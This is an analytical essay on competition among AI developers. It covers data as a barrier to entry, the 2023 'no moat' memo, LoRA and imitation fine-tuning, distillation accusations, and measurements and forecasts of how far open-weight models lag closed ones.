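Records of how customers use AI agents could again give an advantage to companies with more customers. When an agent repairs a program, the record shows what it tried, whether the repair worked and whether the customer kept it. A company with more customers gets more of these records and can use them to train a better agent, which can attract more customers. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, though the change didn't apply to its business customers.

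There is little public evidence that such records have given the leaders a lasting advantage. Open-weight models are only about four months behind in 2026, so any advantage hasn't yet produced a long lead, though the lead might be longer without distillation.

### The dispute over barriers to entry

Manne and Auer concluded from OpenAI's success that having enough data matters more than having the most. They also cited the older examples of Google, which overtook Yahoo with far less data, and Uber, which had no customer records when it challenged taxi companies that had them. The most useful data is often specific to the problem a company wants to solve, so a travel start-up would learn more from a booking site than from Facebook. But they said the market was still changing, and that the older technology giants might become OpenAI's strongest competitors.

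Abbott and Marar, who had two more years of evidence, see fierce competition among AI developers. They point out that by November 2024, 17 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals in 2023. But in the market figures they cite for December 2025, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, still accounted for 73.9% of chatbot use.

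Abbott and Marar's conclusion also depends on how they define a barrier to entry. They count an entry cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a policy to remove it. They also don't count the price of data if a newcomer can raise the money from investors. A start-up that needs $1 billion for data may therefore face no barrier by their definition. A regulator who wants to know how many companies can afford to compete could reach the opposite conclusion from the same cost.

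One of their examples is also doubtful. They write that xAI trained its Grok model entirely on public web data, but according to the source they cite, Grok 3 also learned from X, Elon Musk's social network. Outsiders can read public posts on X, but X's owner controls access to them.

The economist Judith Chevalier replied to Varian in the same volume as his chapter. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization"* (2019), she accepted that data might bring diminishing returns, but thought exclusive data could sometimes give an incumbent a "nearly insurmountable advantage". She compared the problem with an American case from 1912, in which a group of railroads controlled the only rail bridges at St. Louis and shut out their rivals.

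Chevalier didn't think forced sharing was an easy remedy. Companies might collect less data if they had to hand it over, but newcomers might also invent less if they couldn't get it. Someone would have to set a price for the data and keep revising it as the market changed. She suggested that regulators also watch for mergers that concentrate data, and that governments consider paying for some datasets.

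In July 2026 the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* led to a decision on how Google must share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. Google has to start by January 2027, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). The duty to share already existed, and the Commission can't impose fines through this kind of proceeding.

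Google had been required to share this data with rivals since March 2024. The trade publication PPC Land reported that Google's first offer excluded chatbots and removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, and that the Commission found no meaningful uptake. The new rules require much more detailed data. They also address Chevalier's pricing problem by basing the price, according to PPC Land, on what sharing the data costs Google rather than on what Google thinks it is worth.

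Rare queries are so important here because any search engine with a modest number of users can learn what people want from common queries, but it takes a very large number of users to learn from searches that hardly anyone makes. Casado and Lauten noticed the same long tail in their chatbot example and concluded that collecting more of it wasn't worth a start-up's money. For a search company, the tail can keep smaller rivals behind.

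Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right. A developer can train a good general model on public text, but a chatbot that has to find an obscure web page may still need data that Google has and its rivals don't.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, objected that the rules would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. The Commission wants the data to be detailed enough for rivals to improve their services, but the unusual searches that would help them most are also more likely to reveal who made them.

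## Cheap fine-tuning and copying: the 2023 "no moat" memo

In 2023 a Google engineer argued that rivals hardly needed to train their own models, because they could cheaply improve models that others had already trained.

Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, posted the memo on an internal Google system in early April. *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) reports that colleagues shared it thousands of times over the next few weeks. It then appeared on a public Discord server, and on 4 May the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it in Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). Patel and Ahmad had checked that the memo was genuine, but they disagreed with it.

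Sernau's account begins with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters that Meta launched on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but they leaked within about a week. By mid-March a Stanford team had trained LLaMA to follow instructions, and a programmer had shown how to repeat this within hours on one consumer graphics card. A model called Vicuna followed, which cost $300 to train. Koala, from the University of California, Berkeley, cost $100, and in more than half of comparisons users either preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference.

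Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He expected open models to overtake OpenAI eventually unless it changed its closed policy, and he doubted that anyone would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He thought giant models were slowing Google down, and that outsiders' small improvements would together outweigh a larger model's head start. He saw Meta as the one clear winner because so many people were improving its model for free.

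Sernau's precedent was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. It had attracted marketplaces, new interfaces and thousands of custom versions, while OpenAI's closed DALL-E had faded. He admitted that language models might not develop the same way.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to the memo that summer in an interview with Nilay Patel for The Verge, *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*. He believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, and he expected Google's researchers to take the company to the forefront of AI because they were competitive.

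### What $100 paid for

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, so the developer needs enough memory to train the whole model and has to store a full new copy for each use. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) described low-rank adaptation, which needs much less memory and storage. The memo credits this method for much of the outsiders' progress.

A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, and changing them all independently takes a million new numbers. A developer can instead pick one number for each row and one for each column, then add to each entry the product of its row's number and its column's number. This changes the whole table using only 2,000 new numbers. The change is less flexible, but the developer can add more sets of row and column numbers if one is not enough. The number of sets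 is called the rank of the update.

In symbols, LoRA replaces a table W₀ with W₀ + BA. The developer leaves W₀ unchanged and trains only B and A, which hold the row and column numbers. In GPT-3, one such table measures 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries, and a rank-4 update to it needs only 98,304 numbers. Hu and colleagues updated only two kinds of table in each layer, which shrank the file for a customised GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In their tests, LoRA matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning.

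LoRA cut the memory needed for training by about two-thirds, which let people fine-tune on cheaper machines, but it made training only about 25% faster. The rest of the saving came from starting with a small model and training it on few examples.

LoRA also doesn't replace the original model, which the user still has to load. Sernau was therefore comparing the price of fine-tuning with the price of a whole model. The $100 didn't include what Meta had spent on LLaMA, or what OpenAI had spent on ChatGPT, even though Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

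He wrote that small improvements can add up because LoRA updates are "stackable", and that the sum of low-rank updates need not have a low rank. The point about rank is correct, since the rank of a sum can be as high as the sum of the ranks. But reaching the full rank of GPT-3's 12,288-wide table would take at least 3,072 rank-4 updates, and updates that different people train for different purposes may interfere with one another.

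Combining LoRA updates became a research topic of its own, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) covers it as one of the field's main branches. People do share many LoRA updates, as Sernau expected. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing public supply of good ones, which developers use to adapt models to specific tasks.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

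Koala's seven developers and one other researcher soon tested the kind of evidence that Sernau had relied on. Their paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), appeared in May, the same month as the leak. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT, most of which came from people who had posted their chats online.

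About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better. Ratings by GPT-4 followed the same trends.

The imitators did no better, however, on standard tests than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes did worse. These tests covered exam questions, factual questions and programming problems. Training on more ChatGPT conversations didn't improve the scores, but starting from a larger model did.

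| Starting model | No imitation | After general ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples aimed at this kind of question closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while fine-tuning on a much bigger set of general conversations widened it.

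The crowd workers had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time, nearly as often as ChatGPT did when it answered the same question again. The imitators also sounded authoritative even when they were wrong. One imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

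This helps explain why Stable Diffusion was a poor guide to language models. People often customize an image generator to get a particular style, which a small update can supply. A chatbot also needs knowledge and reasoning ability, and these come mostly from pre-training.

Gudibande and colleagues tested only small models and simple imitation, and they acknowledged that cleverer methods might work better. They advised open-model developers to build better base models, and they expected companies with a real lead in capability to be the hardest to displace. Their advice held up well, because the open models that later caught up with ChatGPT were new models that their developers had pre-trained at great expense.

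### Scoring the memo

Sernau gave no deadlines, so these verdicts are provisional.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open models will eclipse OpenAI unless it changes its closed policy | Wrong so far | OpenAI is still at the frontier and still keeps its best models closed |
| People won't pay for restricted models when free ones are about as good | Wrong | Anthropic's revenue reached $33.2 billion in nine months |
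| Giant models slow their makers down | Wrong | The leaders release new models much more often than in 2023 |
| Small updates add up and overcome a disadvantage in size | Wrong | Open models caught up through new pre-training |
| Meta is the clear winner | Wrong | Meta lost its lead in open models and isn't ahead in closed ones |
| Developers can't control misuse, because people can pick a free model instead | Partly right | Free models are capable, but the newest abilities reach them later |
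| Hassabis: Google will reach the forefront | Right | Google is one of the three companies at the frontier |

In April 2023, Sernau thought the best open models were already almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis later checked this kind of claim with standard tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 2, which Meta released after the memo, scored 39.9 on a combination of four benchmarks, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models didn't close that gap until July 2024, when Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the small models Sernau admired.

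Seven weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, and moved ahead again. Cloutier and colleagues found the same cycle in each period since 2022: a leading company makes an advance, others work out how, and the gap closes in about half the time it took in the previous cycle. Sernau was therefore right that secrets don't last and that capability gets cheaper, but wrong to expect the followers to take the leaders' places.

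The memo's view of giant models fared worse, since the companies that built them clearly kept releasing models. The leading companies released one every 213 days on average in the first of these periods. In the latest period, which began in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged one every 51 days. Some of these releases may be updates to existing models, which would be closer to Sernau's advice. He was also right that Google should take small versions seriously.

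Small models did improve greatly. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o with about a sixth as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1 model. But Alibaba achieved this by pre-training it on 18 trillion tokens, the expensive approach that Sernau thought outsiders could avoid.

### Why people still pay

Sernau's prediction about payment depended on free models being good enough, and he believed that they nearly were already. Customers have paid far more since then, though a defender could say that free models have never been quite good enough to test the prediction.

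Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). In its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record, the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each. It ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

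People pay partly because benchmarks don't measure everything they want. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, may beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, yet SemiAnalysis's own staff prefer Fable for daily work. They credit Anthropic's products as well as its model, and suspect that developers tune their models to do well on public tests.

Switching providers is also inconvenient. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that the company's real moat is Claude Code, a programming agent that customers have built into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. It estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, but the difficulty of switching doesn't fade in the same way.

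Running a model costs money even when its weights are free, because it requires chips. Many customers pay a hosting company to supply them. One of these companies, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. So open models have found a large market, but so far they haven't taken away the leaders' customers.

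Revenue is good evidence that people will pay, but weaker evidence that the business will stay profitable. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, or 27 times its revenue over nine months. If open models force prices down before the company has paid for all that, Sernau's worry could still come true for its shareholders.

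Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's third quarter a disappointment because revenue grew only 45% in three months. He blames several things, including customers' dislike of some Anthropic models and an impressive new model from OpenAI. By his account, another closed developer was at least as much of a threat to Anthropic as free alternatives were.

### Meta after LLaMA

For a while Meta looked like the winner Sernau had predicted. Fortune (2024) described Llama 2 as the start of a "remarkable comeback" and judged that Llama 3 had mostly caught up with its closed rivals. When the largest Llama 3.1 model came out in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry (Quartz, *Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta's newest AI model to become the industry standard*). In an open letter the same day, he wrote that he expected this to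 happen from 2025.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Cloutier and colleagues say that its Maverick version ended the momentum that DeepSeek had given open models that January. Maverick had ranked second on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. But Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation, so crowd votes again made the released model look stronger than it was.

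Meta began to overhaul its AI work that summer, and in 2026 it replaced Llama with the Muse family. It has published the weights of some Muse models but not others. In August, Fortune (2026) presented Muse Glimmer as Meta's return to open models. The next month, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

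In October Meta released both closed and open-weight models within a few days. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced its two most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which are both closed. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, developers can reach Muse Wonder through Meta's own services, while Muse Wonder Full is only for subscribers to its programming tool. Three days later the company published the weights of a different model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). That model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time.

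Zuckerberg's prediction therefore had not come true by its deadline, and it still hasn't for the models that replaced Llama. Meta says the Muse Wonder models lead on tasks for personal and professional agents. But in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its overall index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That comparison did not include Muse Wonder Full.

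Meta doesn't lead in open models either. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", but the model is still behind Chinese ones that came out months earlier. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

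Sernau's case for Meta depended on people continuing to build on Meta's design. Meta did get the free labour he described, but it had no way to stop those people from switching as soon as someone published a better design.

### Distillation, the stronger form of copying

Chinese developers came much closer to the frontier than the imitators of 2023, and their American rivals say copying is part of the reason. Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger one's output, as was done with Koala. The newer efforts differ in scale, in the quality of the starting model and in the kind of help the stronger model provides.

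Koala's developers mostly copied finished answers. A developer can also collect a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, so that its own model learns how to reach an answer as well as what the answer looks like. Or it can let its model attempt a problem many times, have the stronger model grade the attempts, and use the grades to train its model through reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues had noted that they hadn't tried the grading method. They had also found that copying works best when it focuses on one ability, and that broadly matching ChatGPT would take an enormous amount of data.

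OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Anthropic's much more detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), said that three Chinese developers had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, in breach of Anthropic's terms, to improve their own models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, which Anthropic regards as Claude's most distinctive strengths.

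If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, 16 million of them would contain about 32 billion tokens, over 200 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 exchanges, which is under 1% of the total and less than twice the number of examples in the Berkeley team's general dataset. DeepSeek may have got more value from each exchange because it used Claude partly as a grader, but it's hard to see how so few could account for most of its progress.

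DeepSeek answered OpenAI's accusation in September 2025, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on R1. It said it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but the web pages in its training data included many answers from OpenAI's models, so R1 might have learned from them indirectly. If that is right, any company that trains on recent web pages is copying the leaders a little. Anthropic's 2026 post includes no reply from the three companies Anthropic accused.

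Fortune (2026) also noted that the line between improper copying and standard industry practice is blurred. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to rivals distilling its models without permission.

Anthropic also warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2023, when their imitation models reproduced ChatGPT's caution and gave fewer toxic answers. Both could be true, because they trained on ordinary conversations that included ChatGPT's refusals, while a developer who collects only programming and reasoning examples would have few refusals to train on.

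Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the catch-up is due to distillation. Anthropic says that the Chinese developers' advances depend on it "in significant part" but gives no figure. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China and wants to show that they work. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks the compute gap by a factor of several, but this isn't based on a measurement.

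Comparing two Chinese developers gives a rough check on how much of the catch-up came from copying Claude. Anthropic accused Moonshot of copying, but not Z.ai. By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, Moonshot took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Z.ai took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If copying Claude explained most of the catch-up, Z.ai should have taken much longer. But the two were measured against different models, and Z.ai may have learned from other companies' models or from copying that Anthropic didn't detect. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the stronger model's outputs.

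## Open-weight models: how far behind they are, and who predicted it

Catch-up times such as Moonshot's 4.8 months and Z.ai's six depend a good deal on how researchers measure them. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two months to ten. Open-weight models are further behind at some tasks than at others, which explains part of that range, but much of it comes from the choice of method.

### How to measure the lag

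Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by picking a test score and counting the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

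By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Release-day figures therefore make open models look closer than they are on an average day. Epoch AI's four-month figure averages the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

Raschka's 93 days is a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open one is today. Investors and officials usually want the forward-looking gap, which is how long an open model will take to match today's best closed one. On 3 December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. No open model had reached that score, so nobody could know the forward-looking gap.

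Once an open model has caught up, the lag is the same length whether it is measured backward from the open model's release or forward from the closed model's, but it is assigned to different dates. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, matched a level that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 130 days earlier. That counts as the lag for January 2025 if measured backward, or for September 2024 if measured forward.

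The difference matters when measuring a trend. If a researcher plots how long open models took to match each closed model from the past year, the closed models that nobody has matched yet can't go on the chart. The recent gaps shown will therefore all be short, and the lag will seem to be shrinking even if it is constant. Backward-looking figures avoid this problem.

### One month behind, or sixteen

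Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. That November, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the model matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. Raschka puts the model's lag at only 71 days.

Both figures can be right, even if they are based on the same test scores. On the index that Epoch AI published in October 2025, Llama 3.1 405B scores 128.05, slightly above GPT-4 (126), which OpenAI released in March 2023, and slightly below GPT-4o (128.42), which came out on 13 May 2024. Llama's lag is 16 months if counted from GPT-4's release, but 71 days if counted from the release of GPT-4o, the first closed model that was as good as Llama.

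The 16-month figure is how long people had to wait for a downloadable model with GPT-4's abilities, while the 71-day figure is how far Meta was behind OpenAI when it released Llama. The first kind of figure is more relevant to someone worried about a particular dangerous ability, and it is longer than the second whenever an open model jumps past several old levels at once.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat near-ties. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, counted as matching GPT-4 although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. By that rule, Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which had come out only 33 days earlier. Open models then stayed level with the best closed ones until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

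In May 2026 Epoch AI showed how much this choice affects the measured lag. It resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. Under a lenient test, which counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these trials, the average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag was six months.

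The choice of benchmarks can also change how far behind open-weight models appear. On the four older benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues combined for this period, Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, well below GPT-4o's 95.5. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o that December, scoring 94.1.

### Where open models are further behind

Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train on its questions because they are on the web, but they can't easily do either when the questions are secret. Epoch AI also finds that open models do worse on private tests, and it suspects that their developers work harder at raising public scores. It warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

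The private figure could be too high, though, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service. A fault in the host's set-up would make the model look worse than it is.

The measured gap also understates the real one because it leaves out unreleased closed models. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until the following April. DeepSeek-R1 came out between those dates. It is usually counted as 130 days behind o1-preview, but OpenAI had already gone well beyond o1-preview when R1 appeared. Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge that they can measure only released models. Open developers also hold models back, but sometimes only for weeks. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 by July 2026 and planned to publish its weights at the end of that month.

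Cyberattack skills have been studied most closely, because a short lag leaves defenders little time to prepare. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did on two kinds of test.

One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

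The other kind of test is a simulated attack on a whole network. AISI's main example has 32 steps, involves about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyberattacks even when new.

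AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether the open models got stuck because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. If they struggle with long plans, they probably also lag on other long tasks, which customers increasingly want AI agents to do.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks, but its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That put GLM-5.2 about four months behind at cyber tasks and six months behind overall. *How far behind is open-source AI?* includes a chart that matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on a popular general index, which puts it only 3.4 months behind.

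The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones in offensive cyber skills. Lyptus measured tasks by how long they take a human, and it estimates that the length of task the best models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models are therefore one doubling behind, and can handle tasks about half as long as closed models can. When the closed models could do tasks that take a human three hours, the open ones could do tasks that take about an hour and a half.

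The gap of four to seven months that AISI found was smaller than the six to ten months of most of 2025. But AISI cautioned that its results didn't show whether open models would soon match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, which scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That was mid-April at the latest, so GLM-5.3 had at best only just matched those advances.

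Epoch AI found a similar lag, about seven months, in a test of how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Few developers are likely to have tuned their models for this task.

An open model may also be too big for most people to run, so people who rely on their own computers wait longer for frontier performance than those who can rent a data centre's chips. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach that level within a year.

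### Is the lag getting shorter?

| Measured by | Period | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by TIME | Up to November 2024 | Leading models on several benchmarks | About 12 months |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
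| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General index | 93 days |

Most of the difference between the first two rows must come from the change of method, rather than from the lag falling by more than two-thirds in a year, because the periods they cover overlap. The 3.5-month average goes back to January 2023, so it includes nearly two years in which open models were about a year behind by Epoch AI's earlier method.

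The second and third rows also don't show that the lag has started to grow, because Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later figure of four months.

A trend on a single index is more informative, but it depends heavily on the starting point. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the widest gap on record is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in late December 2024. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, which was a little over four months behind by Raschka's measure. The gap shrinks steeply if the trend starts with V3 but barely changes if it starts with R1. On the 17 benchmarks with public and private tests, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

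### The trend line that reached zero

In June 2026, a chart circulating on Twitter showed open models catching up on the Intelligence Index. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the data and extended it until the lag reached zero, about six months later. That date gave him his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). He suggested that readers cash in their pensions and spend the time left on a remote island.

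He then explained why he didn't believe it. Artificial Analysis also publishes results for 18 separate benchmarks, and Dborin repeated the calculation for each one. The average lag was almost constant throughout the period, at just under five months. In programming, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other tests the gap had grown moderately.

Extending the line at all was also a problem, because a line that reaches zero in December goes below zero in January. That would mean open models had overtaken closed ones, and the data contained no reason to expect that.

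Raschka published his measurements on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon had released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, two days earlier, and it was 175 days behind when it came out. The best open model was about 3.4 months behind in June and 3.1 months behind in December, so the lag had barely changed. The comparison isn't exact, because Raschka and Dborin used different indexes from the same firm.

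Dborin, who predicted a constant lag, made the better forecast. A lag of five months looks too long for a general index and somewhat too short for cyber skills, roughly as one would expect from an average over very different tests.

### Forecasts that open models would catch up

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probabilities for future events into a community forecast. In September 2023, it opened the question *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable*, on whether people would be able to download a model as good as the original GPT-4 before 2025. The question resolved Yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Another Metaculus question, *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, had a deadline of 2027 and also resolved Yes.

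The community's final forecast was 99% in both cases, but the forecasters deserve little credit for that because they can often tell what the answer will be by the end of a question like this.

In October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison posted the Metaculus question *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (2023) for several future years. In the run-up to 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance for 1 January 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. A small group answering a related question on Metaculus put the chance at 20%. The 2025 question resolved Yes, and Metaculus annulled the one for 2026.

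Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The community's 15% forecast scored 0.72 because the event happened, much worse than a 50% forecast would have. One result can't show that the community's forecasts were generally bad, since events with a 15% chance do happen. But the error is in the same direction as the underestimates of benchmark progress that Prieto found on the same site.

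The Yes resolution is good evidence that open models did better than most forecasters expected, but not that they had caught up. DeepSeek V3 came out six days before the deadline and was nearly ten months behind on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI had released o1, a much stronger model, earlier that month. Evidently, an open model could count as "frontier" under the question without matching the best closed model.

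In one of two relevant predictions, Benaich forecast in 2024 that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks. The State of AI Report counts this as correct, because DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 on two sets of mathematics problems and a programming test. The forecast was good, and more precise than most, but it compared open models with o1 rather than with OpenAI's newest model, and OpenAI had announced o3 before R1 came out.

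His 2025 forecast was that a Chinese company would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. In July 2026, Kimi K3 took first place for web development, one of Arena's several leaderboards. The report counts this as a hit too, while noting that it wasn't an overall lead. His examples suggest he meant a general ranking, so half credit seems fairer.

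Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went much further in October 2023, writing that open-source models "will soon become unbeatable. Period." Manifold's play-money prediction market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* resolved No. It would have resolved Yes if Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, had judged that open models were clearly more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones by the end of 2025.

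LeCun's case is stronger on price than on capability. In 2026, AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time, and the average cost was $0.28 for DeepSeek and $12.50 for Claude. A customer with only such tasks would save nearly 98% by switching. But to be "unbeatable", open models would also have to match closed models on harder tasks, where the closed models were still ahead.

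Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models won't keep up with closed ones in every area. It rejects the popular idea that all models will eventually reach the same ceiling and become alike.

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: a downloadable model as good as GPT-4 (99% at the end) | End of 2024 | Right, but the 99% came late |
| Metaculus: a frontier open-source model is unlikely (15%) | 1 January 2025 | Wrong side of 50%, by the question's own definition of "frontier" |
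| State of AI Report: an open model surpasses o1 | 2025 edition | Right |
| State of AI Report: a Chinese company tops a major leaderboard | 2026 edition | Partly right. It led in web development only |
| LeCun: open models soon become unbeatable | None | Wrong. Three years is too long for "soon" |
| Dborin's trend line: no lag | 3 December 2026 | Wrong, as Dborin expected |
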